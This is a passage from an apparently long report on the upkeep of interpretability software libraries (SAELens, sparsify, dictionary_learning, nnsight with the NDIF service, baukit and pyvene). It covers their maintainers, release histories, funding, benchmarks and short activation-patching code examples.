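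SAELens' *Usage Guide* also warns about the weight adjustments that TransformerLens makes by default. Most SAEs were trained on a model's raw activations, so they may not work on a model with folded and centred weights. The guide advises users of the older TransformerLens design to load the model with a separate function that skips the adjustments.

### From Bloom's account to Decode Research

SAELens began as Bloom's personal repository. David Chanin, then a contributor, turned it into an installable package with automatic releases, according to SAELens' changelog. Version 0.1.0 reached PyPI on 6 April 2024, about a week after Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over TransformerLens.

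In February 2025 the README listed two maintainers, Bloom and Chanin. By December the list had grown to four, with the addition of Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong, and the repository had 58 contributors on GitHub. The repository had also moved to Decode Research's account, probably in October 2025, since the developers updated its address throughout the documentation on the 27th. Decode also runs Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up what individual features respond to. Decode takes donations for SAELens and Neuronpedia together.

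SAELens has four maintainers, but it is probably less safe from abandonment than that sounds, because David Chanin may still do most of the work. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the library as "actively developed by David Chanin" and names nobody else, although Duong was contributing to reviews in autumn 2025.

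It is also unclear whether SAELens has had to continue without its founder. Bloom is still listed as a maintainer, and there was no public handover like the two at TransformerLens. The project would probably continue without Bloom because Chanin has been involved since the first packaged version, but losing Chanin would be more serious.

Chanin, who maintains SAELens, is an SAE researcher, whereas software engineers now maintain TransformerLens. A maintainer who needs the library for their own papers has a good reason to keep it working and will notice quickly when it lacks something. They lose that reason if they start researching another method.

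### Why there are so many versions

The piwheels page for *sae-lens* lists 146 full versions between 6 April 2024 and 18 July 2025, about one every three days. SAELens had about 110 releases in roughly the year when TransformerLens had 25, though this doesn't mean that its developers did four times as much work.

SAELens uses python-semantic-release, which reads a label on each accepted change, such as "fix" or "feat" (a new feature), and raises the version number by the same convention that TransformerLens follows. It then publishes the new version automatically, so the number of releases is closer to a count of accepted changes than a count of times someone decided a release was justified.

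Some of those changes are tiny. Version 6.12.1 came out 35 minutes after 6.12.0, on 10 September 2025, to correct the first letter of a researcher's surname. Two weeks later, 6.12.2 fixed a typo that caused a misleading warning. Even the major version number can rise for a small reason. Renaming the batch-size settings was enough for 2.0.0, according to its changelog, and 3.0.0 followed 18 days later.

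Version 6 was a much larger change. The developers published five trial versions, starting in April 2025, before releasing it on 14 July. They reorganised the training code and gave each kind of SAE its own configuration class, which should make it easier to add a new kind without affecting the others. SAELens' release notes list 15 versions in October 2025 alone. These included two new SAE designs and a way to resume interrupted training.

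The newest version on record is 6.20.1, from 28 October 2025, which only changed the publishing settings. Work must have continued after that, because SAELens had gained a new benchmark by April 2026.

### One class moves, and the library opens up

For a short time, TransformerLens and SAELens both had code for inserting SAEs into a model. TransformerLens had added two classes, HookedSAE for the SAE itself and HookedSAETransformer for a model that accepts SAEs. Meyer removed this code for version 2.0 in favour of SAELens' implementation, according to Safety's copy of the TransformerLens release notes. By July 2024, SAELens' developers were extending their version of HookedSAETransformer with an option to add back the reconstruction error.

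Here a maintainer deleted working code because another project would maintain it, which is good evidence that tools can build on one another. It probably helped that Bloom had just maintained TransformerLens and was now running SAELens. Two laboratories with little contact might have kept both versions.

The move tied SAELens closely to TransformerLens, since HookedSAETransformer extends TransformerLens' model class. Users can now also collect activations from a Hugging Face model, with a plain hook or through nnsight, and pass them to the SAE. This works because a trained SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module that accepts any activation of the right size. The main nuisance is that the same point in the model has a different name in each library.

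SAELens also has a class called SAETransformerBridge, which wraps the new model class in TransformerLens 3 and supports models the older class never did, such as Gemma 3. The usage guide, written while TransformerLens 3 was in beta, recommends the older class wherever both work because it is more mature. But TransformerLens' maintainers plan for their next major version to remove the model class that the older SAELens class is built on. SAELens will then have to move its users to the bridge or keep depending on an old release of TransformerLens.

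### Do the rivals need separate code?

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has its own trainer, called sparsify. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* presents it as a simple library with few settings. Its main selling point is that it computes activations as needed instead of storing them on disk. One layer of Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 numbers for each token (a word or part of one), so at two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens would take up about 4.6 terabytes. But without stored activations, the model has to run again each time a researcher tries new training settings on the same text.

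SAELens can draw activations from the model during training, although EleutherAI names it as an example of a library that stores them on disk. The settings in SAELens' *Training SAEs* include a buffer that holds a limited number of batches and can be refilled this way. EleutherAI may also add storage to its own library later. Whether to store activations could have been an option in one shared library.

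EleutherAI considers TopK better than the L1 penalty in every respect and doesn't plan to support L1, while SAELens supports both and several newer designs. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, where each feature's strength varied widely, L1 SAEs recovered the features' directions better than the four newer designs they tried, which is some reason to keep the choice open. But someone who has settled on TopK and wants to train on a very large model may be better off with sparsify, which can spread the SAEs for different layers over several GPUs.

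The other main rival, dictionary_learning, comes from Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, and gets its activations through nnsight. According to an early version of its README, users should copy the repository into their own project and import it from there. This suits researchers who want to modify the training code, but copies don't receive later corrections and don't show up in counts of dependents.

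Separate codebases also mean that developers implement the same idea several times. In October 2025, SAELens added training for Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from a small group of features first and then from progressively larger groups. Five days later, the developers changed the code to match dictionary_learning, so an SAE trained between the two changes may differ slightly from one trained afterwards. The developers of the two projects evidently follow each other's work, and Chanin has a fork of dictionary_learning, but in this case they copied the design instead of sharing code.

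The evidence of upkeep is uneven:

| Library | Latest dated evidence of work |
|---|---|
| SAELens | New benchmark, announced in April 2026 |
| sparsify | Version 1.3.0, uploaded in August 2025 or later |
| dictionary_learning | No recent commit date; SAELens followed its Matryoshka code in October 2025 |
| lm_saes | Trial version published on 18 April 2026 |

The date for sparsify is inferred from the Python version EleutherAI used for the upload. The last library, lm_saes, comes from the research group OpenMOSS. PyPI's *lm_saes* (2026) lists the installable file at 1.8 kilobytes, which is too small for a trainer, so the package may only point to code elsewhere. SAELens has the best evidence of continuing maintenance, but none of these dates is recent enough to show whether a library passes the 180-day test in December 2026.

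Separate trainers made sense when nobody knew which design would work, and it is still reasonable to maintain sparsify separately for very large models. Otherwise the differences seem too small to justify maintaining so many libraries, since they all train a small network and most of their differences could be settings in a single library.

An abandoned SAE training library does less damage than an abandoned TransformerLens would, because the SAEs it trained remain usable. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses public SAEs from EleutherAI and from dictionary_learning, and applies the arithmetic of the library that trained each one, which takes a few lines of code. SAELens also accepts loaders for other libraries' SAEs, so researchers can compare them without running several packages.

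### Agreeing on how to evaluate SAEs

The rival developers have cooperated more on evaluation than on training code. Three of SAELens' four maintainers and two of dictionary_learning's three developers co-wrote *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures, such as how well people can interpret the features and how cleanly different concepts separate. They also released more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds.

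Better scores on the older measures did not reliably mean better results in practice. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on those measures but were much better at separating concepts. Other researchers have adopted the procedure. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows it to test a change to how SAEs learn. Its training runs take about 13 minutes on one GPU.

But SAEBench has to judge SAEs without knowing the right answer, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Its scores also vary enough between runs to hide small improvements, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Their own benchmark, SynthSAEBench, is an extension of SAELens that avoids both problems by using artificial data:

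1. It creates 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of only 768 dimensions, so that they overlap.
2. For each sample, it chooses which features are active. Some tend to occur together, and others, like "golden retriever" under "dog", can occur only when a more general feature does.
3. It adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to produce an artificial activation.
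4. The SAE sees only the activations, and the benchmark compares the features it learns with the real ones.

The Matryoshka design scored highest, with an F1 of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.974. Another design, matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding the features, so a low reconstruction error can be misleading.

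These results count against current SAEs because the artificial features are straight directions, as the method assumes. The benchmark can therefore expose a weak design, but a good score doesn't guarantee success on a language model, whose features may not be straight directions. At least one other paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), uses it to examine SAE benchmarks, with 35 SAEs and several deliberately damaged ones for comparison.

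### If researchers lose interest in SAEs

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that the detector had not seen in training. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar disguises. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction was also worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

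The team's decision also drew on similar problems found by other groups, including Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably put too much effort into SAEs, but they kept them as a tool and thought some further research was worthwhile. For instance, SAEs had helped them find misleading patterns in their own data, though other methods might have worked too. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, co-wrote both papers and SAEBench.

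SAELens's development did not slow after March 2025, which suggests that it did not depend heavily on the team's support. The library had 12 releases in the first three months of 2025 and 20 between the start of April and 18 July. Release counts are a poor way to compare two libraries, but more informative within one library that publishes the same way throughout. The version 6 rewrite also came after the decision.

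Google later released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs and related networks for its Gemma 3 models, with instructions for SAELens on the download page. Large companies can evidently publish SAEs while doing less research on improving them. For a library that loads SAEs, the supply of new ones may matter more than how many people are working on better designs.

Research has continued elsewhere too. Anthropic published new SAE work in June 2026, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) covers 138 studies, most of them from 2024 to 2026. But papers take months to write and publish, so such a survey might not show a recent decline in interest.

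Decode shows signs of shifting away from SAEs. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues wrote that Neuronpedia used SAELens heavily. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, still announced new SAEs in May and June, but its headlines were increasingly about other methods, such as natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. In August, Lin (2026) announced interp-engine, which Decode had built from scratch to run all of Neuronpedia's production work. It gives fast access to activations for many methods, so it competes more directly with TransformerLens and nnsight than with SAELens. Lin expects Decode to keep maintaining it because Neuronpedia relies on it. If Neuronpedia's users move on from SAEs, the site would rely less on SAELens, and the library's upkeep would depend largely on whether Chanin still wanted to work on SAEs.

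## nnsight: a library attached to a shared computing service

nnsight has far more money behind it than TransformerLens or SAELens. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it under a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that runs until April 2028. The same team operates the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service for experiments on models too large for most researchers' own machines. Researchers send experiments to NDIF through nnsight, so the team can't neglect the library without harming the service.

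### One experiment, step by step

With nnsight, a researcher writes the experiment inside a block of Python code, and the library carries it out while the model runs. The earlier test with France and Italy is an example of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. For GPT-2 and a recent version of nnsight, it looks roughly like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
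gpt2 = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with gpt2.trace("The capital of France is"):
    saved = gpt2.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1].save()

with gpt2.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    gpt2.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1] = saved
    scores = gpt2.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

The first trace runs GPT-2 on the sentence about France and saves the output of one component of layer 5 at the last word. The second runs the sentence about Italy, replaces the same output with the saved values, and saves the scores for the next word. The researcher doesn't have to attach or remove hooks. nnsight discards anything not marked with `.save()` after the run, so unwanted activations don't fill the memory.

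The researcher compares the scores of two words to see whether the patch mattered. Suppose "Rome" normally scores 4 points higher than "Paris", but only 1 point higher after the patch. The copied activations then carried some of the information about the country, though not enough to change the prediction.

The October 2024 README, which Ecosyste.ms keeps, has a cruder example with real output. It replaces the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word as it enters the model) of ten underscores with those of "Madison square garden is located in the city of New". GPT-2 then continues the underscores with "York City." This is expected, since the embeddings contain the whole sentence, but it confirms that the replacement works.

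nnsight runs the original model under its original names, so the code above would need different names for Llama. TransformerLens gives every model the same names, and nnterp, a package built on nnsight, does something similar.

### From recorded operations to waiting code

Before version 0.5, nnsight recorded the experiment first and ran it afterwards. Expressions such as `.output` returned placeholders, and the library wrote down every calculation that involved one. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, call this record an intervention graph. They start from the model's own computation, C = (V, A, E), where V contains the values, A the operations and E the arrows between them. An intervention is then

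I = {C′, G, S}

- C′ is a small graph of the researcher's own operations, with values V′ and operations A′.
- G ⊆ V × A′ contains the getters, arrows that carry a value from the model to the researcher's operations.
- S ⊆ V′ × A contains the setters, arrows that carry a result back into the model.

If a researcher doubles a layer's output, for instance, a getter passes the output to the multiplication and a setter passes the doubled value to the next layer. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher therefore can't insert a value from layer 8 into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 8's value depends on layer 5's.

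At the end of the code block, nnsight joined the researcher's graph to the model's and ran them together. The graph was ordinary data, so the library could also save it as text and send it to another computer. But placeholders had no values while Python was going through the block, so an ordinary `if` statement couldn't test whether an activation was above some threshold.

Version 0.5 works differently. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, written for AI coding tools, describes the steps:

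1. nnsight takes the source code of the block and skips the block itself.
2. It runs that code in a separate thread, which the computer can pause and resume.
3. When the code asks for an activation, the thread pauses until the model reaches that point.
4. A PyTorch hook passes the real activation to the thread, and the model waits until the thread asks for another one or finishes.

Ordinary `if` statements now work because they have real numbers to test. However, the researcher has to write the lines in the order the model computes. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, since the model has already passed layer 2. A less obvious problem occurs in text generation, where a loop over all the generated words, with no set number of words, keeps waiting for another one after the model has stopped. nnsight then skips the rest of the block and gives only a warning.

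Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, unsafe for several people sharing one model because it runs whatever code a researcher supplies. The graph was supposed to avoid this problem. Newer versions of nnsight work from the researcher's code again, which weakens the safety argument, so NDIF presumably needs other restrictions on what that code can do.

### How NDIF works

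Adding `remote=True` to a trace sends the experiment to NDIF. The researcher's machine needs only an outline of the model, without its weights. NDIF runs the model with the requested changes and returns the saved values. In the patching example, the saved value could be a single number, the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", instead of the scores for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

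A very large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits its weights among several. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, each part of the model receives the whole experiment but handles only its own share of the weights, and one part collects the results. Researchers can share a loaded model because each change applies only to the run that requested it. On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher would have to reserve GPUs and load a separate copy.

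The GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists eight H200s and 24 older A40s. It labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, "warm". Presumably a hot model is already loaded, and NDIF can load a warm one on request. The two larger models probably can't be loaded at the same time, because the H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total and Llama 405B needs 810 at two bytes per weight. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so it wouldn't fit in the remaining 320 gigabytes even at one byte per weight.

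The service opened in stages. In December 2024, NDIF was still taking applications for a pilot with Llama 405B, and in autumn 2025 it recruited testers for a system that loads other models on request. The service is now open to everyone who qualifies, which according to NDIF's *The Fabric* means educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The website probably dates from the first half of 2026, judging by the number of GitHub stars it mentions. The November 2026 README still explains how to run experiments remotely.

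Anyone can use nnsight on their own hardware, and the server code is public too. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany has used that code to set up a European counterpart called eDIF, which researchers also reach through nnsight.

### The grant

NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern to build NDIF. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, gives the award period as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF commits the money in instalments, and by August 2025 it had committed $6,191,643, up from $1,609,400 at the start. About $2.8 million of the announced sum was not yet committed.

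The NDIF grant pays for the library, the computing service and a national training programme. Even a small share of it would be a lot for this field. Bryce Meyer asked for $30,000 to manage TransformerLens for most of 2025, which is one three-hundredth of the grant.

### The case for a shared service

In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that interpretability research lags behind the best models, partly because those models are hard to run. As evidence, they took 184 papers from the survey by Ferrando and colleagues and looked up how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives about 25%. When a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40%.

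This shows which models people studied, but not why. Lack of GPUs is a likely reason, since running a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. But small models are also quicker to work with and easier to understand, so many researchers might choose them even with free access to larger ones. Usage figures for Llama 405B on NDIF would be better evidence of an unmet need.

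The paper also compares nnsight with three other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. These are the average times in seconds for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Library | Loading the model | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 |

TransformerLens took longer to load, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. The test predates TransformerBridge. TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long as nnsight to do patching on the older GPT-2 XL (0.205 seconds against 0.073). Otherwise the libraries were about equally fast, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people working on their own GPUs should choose by features and ease of use.

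Remote use had a clearer advantage. The team ran the same task on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, both on their own machine and through NDIF. Loading time on their own machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster from about 3 billion weights upwards.

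This advantage matters most to someone who runs a few short experiments. A researcher who works with the same model all day would only have to load it once locally, while the remote service adds a network delay to every request. The public service can also have a queue, and since January 2026 nnsight has shown users how long their job has been waiting.

The last comparison was with Petals, a system that spreads a large model over many people's computers. The team installed both systems on one server and connected to it over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. Petals and NDIF ran a model at about the same speed. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back. For a model the size of Llama 70B, the activations for 32 sentences of 20 tokens each would come to about 10 megabytes in each direction.

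*vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of a newer rival tool, reports that the tool runs 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU. The tool builds on vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. Its developers acknowledge that it is less flexible than nnsight and that a planned version of nnsight closes the speed gap. nnsight's team had rebuilt its own vLLM support in December 2025, so they were evidently working on speed too.

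### Three years of releases

Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman created the nnsight repository under a personal account on 20 October 2023, and it later moved to the NDIF team's account. A year later it had 58 version tags. The release notes list ten versions from 0.5.6 on 29 September 2025 to 0.5.15 on 13 January 2026, or about one every 12 days. The latest version is 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026 according to NDIF's *nnsight* page on PyPI. That is 12 days before 5 December, well within the 180-day limit.

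Interest has grown too, at least as measured by stars. The counts come from Ecosyste.ms, a copy of NDIF's GitHub page, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, in that order:

| Date | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2024 | 388 | 36 |
| 19 January 2026 | 777 | 66 |
| About June 2026 | 951 | 91 |

The library gained about 26 stars a month between the first two dates and more than 30 a month after that. NDIF's server code had only 45 stars around June 2026, which makes sense because few people need to run their own server. By the project's own count, more than 110 published papers have used nnsight or NDIF. That count is better evidence of use than stars, though it doesn't separate the team's papers from those by outsiders.

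All these versions precede 1.0, the point before which developers promise no compatibility under semantic versioning, and nnsight's team has made incompatible changes. The switch to threads in version 0.5 was the largest. The team kept the old `.save()` method so that code for version 0.4 would still work, but a script that reads layers out of order may now stop with an error. Version 0.5.14 removed a setting for connecting to NDIF, although only the last digit of the version number had changed.

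A later change is easier to miss because old scripts can still run. In the examples on NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns several items, and `output[0]` selects the activations for all the texts in a batch. In the examples for 0.8.4, the layer returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` selects only those for the first text. An old script that uses `output[0][:] = 0` to switch off a layer would still be correct with one text, but with ten it would switch off the layer only for the first.

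The change probably came from Hugging Face, since nnsight returns whatever the original model produces. Installing the old versions usually avoids such problems, but it may not work for a remote experiment, because the NDIF team decides what the server runs. A script for version 0.4 sends a graph, which a newer server may no longer accept.

### Who does the work

It is hard to say how many people nnsight depends on. Ecosyste.ms' record from October 2024 has no commit statistics for the library, so there is no development distribution score to compare with other projects. The ICLR paper has 20 authors, but they also worked on the server, the survey and the experiments.

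A small staff appears to do most of the work, judging by the release notes. Fiotto-Kaufman is credited with changes in versions 0.5.8 and 0.5.15. Version 0.5.14 contained 59 commits, and only the "NDIF Team" and one outside contributor are thanked in its notes. The outsider, under the account name Butanium, made useful repairs to the vLLM support. Outsiders have also written teaching material and adapted other libraries to nnsight, but this doesn't mean they could take over its maintenance.

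Before the grant, the team described itself as small in a 2024 post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*. A follow-up announced that the NSF money would pay for engineers. NDIF has since advertised a summer engineering fellowship as well as full-time and part-time jobs.

Version 0.5.14 is a good example of the work that paid time makes possible. Besides new features, it added about 5,600 lines of documentation, reorganised the tests and made the display for remote jobs clearer. At TransformerLens, much of this kind of work had to wait until Meyer arrived.

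### After April 2028

There is reason to expect nnsight to last, because its developers are paid and depend on it themselves. If a new version of PyTorch breaks the library, remote experiments stop, and the team has to fix it. People who use nnsight only on their own machines get the same fix. David Chanin's research gives him a similar reason to maintain SAELens, but one person can change research topics more easily than a team can drop a service it has promised to a funder. The NSF award record also lists the library as part of the funded work.

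I don't think the record so far proves much about survival, though. nnsight was already public six months before the grant began, so the money didn't create it. Fiotto-Kaufman was still making changes in January 2026, so nobody has yet had to maintain it without its first author. TransformerLens has already been maintained without its first author, and with far less money. The grant has clearly paid for fast development, which could end when the grant does.

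The main risk is that the staff and the service depend on the same grant. The award record lists no planned subawards to other institutions, so the work is concentrated at Northeastern. If NSF doesn't renew the grant and no other funder steps in, the engineers may leave at about the same time as NDIF closes. The library would then lose its maintainers and the service that was their main reason for maintaining it. Volunteer projects can also lose a maintainer suddenly, but their users don't usually lose access to the models as well.

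A new maintainer would have a fair amount to learn. nnsight reads its users' source code, coordinates threads, and contains a compiled extension that adds `.save()` to every Python object. Because of that extension, version 0.8.4 comes as 24 installation files, for Python 3.10 to 3.14 on different operating systems. A new version of Python comes out every year, and somebody has to build and test the files for it. Otherwise, users must compile the library themselves or keep an old version of Python. baukit, from the same research group, is much simpler and should need less upkeep.

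Some of the team's decisions would make a handover easier. The code is under a permissive licence, and the repository no longer belongs to a personal account. GitHub now uploads new versions to PyPI automatically, so publishing doesn't have to depend on one person's password. eDIF may matter more than any of this, because its operators also need a working nnsight. They would be obvious candidates to take over if Northeastern stopped maintaining it, provided they had money for engineers as well as GPUs.

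## baukit and pyvene: libraries from single laboratories

David Bau, whose group at Northeastern also develops nnsight, published baukit in 2022 as a personal toolkit, and a Stanford group released pyvene in January 2024. People outside those groups have used both libraries, so neither is quite a one-lab codebase, meaning software that almost nobody uses except the group that wrote it. Upkeep is the larger concern, since baukit's last commit was in February 2024 and pyvene's last release was in May 2025.

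### Reading and editing a layer with baukit

David Bau describes *baukit* (2022) on its GitHub page as "a kit of David's secret tools". Besides code for hooks, it contains notebook widgets, running statistics, data loaders and helpers for batch jobs. Bau documents some of this and tells users to read the code for the rest.

The main tool, Trace, attaches a hook to a layer that the researcher picks by name. With baukit, the earlier test with France and Italy looks roughly like this:

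```python
from baukit import Trace
layer = "transformer.h.5.mlp"

with Trace(gpt2, layer) as france:
    gpt2(**france_tokens)

def swap(output):
    output[:, -1] = france.output[:, -1]
    return output

with Trace(gpt2, layer, edit_output=swap):
    scores = gpt2(**italy_tokens).logits
```

The first block saves the layer's output, and the second passes the new output through `swap` before the model continues. baukit removes the hook at the end of each block. In plain PyTorch, it is easy to forget to remove the hook, and a leftover hook changes every later run. A second tool, TraceDict, does the same for several layers at once.

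Users install baukit from GitHub instead of PyPI, so there are no PyPI downloads or dependents to count. Everyone who has installed it since February 2024 has received the same code, which helps anyone repeating an experiment. But the repository belongs to Bau's personal account, and the installation command would stop working if the repository disappeared.

### Where baukit's users went

One well-known project that used baukit is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method by Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues for making language models more truthful. It shifts the activations of a few attention heads in chosen directions as the model generates text. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, it raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The code, in likenneth's *honest_llama* repository, relied on baukit's TraceDict, and its README strongly recommends baukit to anyone working on the internals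 of neural networks.

In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, pyvene's main developer, packaged ITI's changes to a Llama 2 model as a file of about 0.14 megabytes that pyvene could load. The ITI repository's main scripts moved to pyvene that September. According to the README, the two libraries gave similar results, but pyvene worked more easily with other open models. The baukit scripts are still in a separate folder for replicating the original paper.

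Bau's group also developed nnsight, and probably shifted its effort there from baukit without announcing a replacement. nnsight's repository appeared four months before baukit's last commit, but baukit's README doesn't direct users to it. The forum post that introduced nnsight, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, compares it with Google DeepMind's Penzai and doesn't mention baukit. ITI, which had used baukit, switched to another laboratory's library.

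### Interventions as configurations

In the baukit example, the change to the model is a Python function. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a configuration, a short list of settings that specifies which layer to change, which part of it, and what kind of change to make. pyvene then attaches hooks that save and overwrite the activations. Researchers can upload the configuration and any trained values to Hugging Face, where others can download them and apply the change to the same base model. For ITI, this meant sharing 0.14 megabytes instead of a modified model of about 13 gigabytes.

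Wu and colleagues argue that swapping activations between runs takes a lot of expertise and code in libraries such as baukit. That seems exaggerated for a single swap, which the example above does in about ten lines. pyvene's configuration helps more when an experiment combines several changes. Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of pyvene code to reproduce the main result of a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

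pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which use the same component once for every step of the input. An ordinary hook runs at every step, whereas pyvene keeps count and acts only at the chosen one.

### A worked example: training an intervention

An intervention in pyvene can contain numbers that are learned from data. In one of the paper's examples, the aim is to find a single direction in GPT-2's activations that carries the information about a country. Slightly shortened, the code is:

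```python
settings = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "component": "block_output",
    "layer": 8,
    "intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention,
    "low_rank_dimension": 1})
model = pv.IntervenableModel(settings, model=gpt2)
result = model(base=spain, sources=italy,
               unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
```

Here `spain` and `italy` stand for the texts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". Position 3, counting from zero, is the name of the country. Let b be the activation at that position for Spain, s the one for Italy, and u a direction of length 1. pyvene replaces b with

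b′ = b + (u·s − u·b)u

The new activation, b′, matches Italy's along u and Spain's in every direction perpendicular to u. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, with b = (3, 1) for Spain, s = (1, 5) for Italy and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then u·b is 2.6 and u·s is 4.6. The difference is 2, so pyvene adds 2u to b, which gives b′ = (4.2, 2.6).

The direction u starts out arbitrary. Training compares the model's prediction with the desired answer, "Rome", and adjusts u to make that answer more likely, while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. The paper's code runs one training step on one pair of countries, enough only to demonstrate the method. Because u has 768 adjustable numbers, training might find a direction that produces "Rome" for this pair but fails for every other. A real experiment needs many pairs, including some held back for testing.

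Wu and colleagues ran a fuller experiment on Pythia-6.9B, a larger language model, to find where it represents gender. They used sentences such as "Sarah walked because she", with 57 different names. A linear probe, which only reads activations, identified the gender almost perfectly at nearly every layer and position. The trained intervention, which has to change the pronoun the model predicts, succeeded in far fewer places. Many activations therefore contained information about gender but had little effect on the predicted pronoun.

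### pyreft, the main package built on pyvene

The same group used trained interventions for a more practical purpose in pyreft, a library for adapting language models to new tasks. Stanford NLP's *pyreft by pyvene* names pyvene as the backbone of the library. Its standard method changes an activation h to

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

R contains a few directions, and W and c are learned numbers. This formula differs from the previous one in using several directions and in taking the new values along them from a learned calculation instead of a second text. The documentation's example for a Llama 2 model uses four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. R and W have 16,384 numbers each and c has four, so training adjusts 32,772 numbers and leaves the model's 6.7 billion weights unchanged. After 36 seconds of training on ten examples, the model answered in emoji, including on a question it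 hadn't seen.

pyreft has attracted more attention than the library underneath it. Around September 2025 it had 1,510 stars and 2,449 downloads in the previous month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pyreft*, while pyvene had 800 stars. Since the same people wrote both packages, pyreft is only weak evidence that laboratories build on one another's tools. ITI's move to pyvene is better evidence, though Wu had helped it along.

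### Who maintains pyvene

PyPI's *recent updates for pyvene* lists 17 releases. Six came out in the first three days, 11 to 13 January 2024, nine more followed that year, and only two came out in 2025. The last of these, version 0.1.8, was released on 26 May 2025 and was still the newest in November 2026. The project's description on PyPI, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, still included the words "under active development" at that time.

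Wu has done most of the work on pyvene. Ecosyste.ms counts 476 commits by 17 people and gives a development distribution score of 0.27, which means the top committer made about 73% of them. That count may be incomplete, because RepositoryStats' *stanfordnlp / pyvene* already listed 639 commits around January 2025. The release notes for version 0.0.8 credit Wu with 18 of the 29 listed changes and Wu's co-authors on the paper with most of the rest. Outsiders added support for two kinds of model.

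On pyvene's *Who are we?* page, the group describes the library as "where we started" and lists pyreft and AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods, among its later work.

### Applying the 180-day rule

The last recorded activity for pyvene is an update on 13 October 2025, shown on a December 2025 copy of Stanford NLP's GitHub page. In June 2026, Good First Issue's *davidbau repositories* still listed baukit's last commit as 22 February 2024.

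| | baukit | pyvene |
|---|---|---|
| Repository created | 15 February 2022 | 6 February 2023 |
| Last recorded activity | 22 February 2024 | 13 October 2025 |
| Inactive since | August 2024 | April 2026, unless there was a later commit |
| Newest PyPI version | None; installed from GitHub | 0.1.8, 26 May 2025 |
| Stars | 252 (June 2026) | 841 (December 2025) |

baukit is clearly inactive. It also gained about 70 stars between January 2025 and June 2026, so people were still finding it long after the last commit. pyvene's status is less certain, but for most users the release date matters more. Someone who installs pyvene from PyPI gets the code from May 2025, without anything the developers changed that autumn.

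### Whether the code still works

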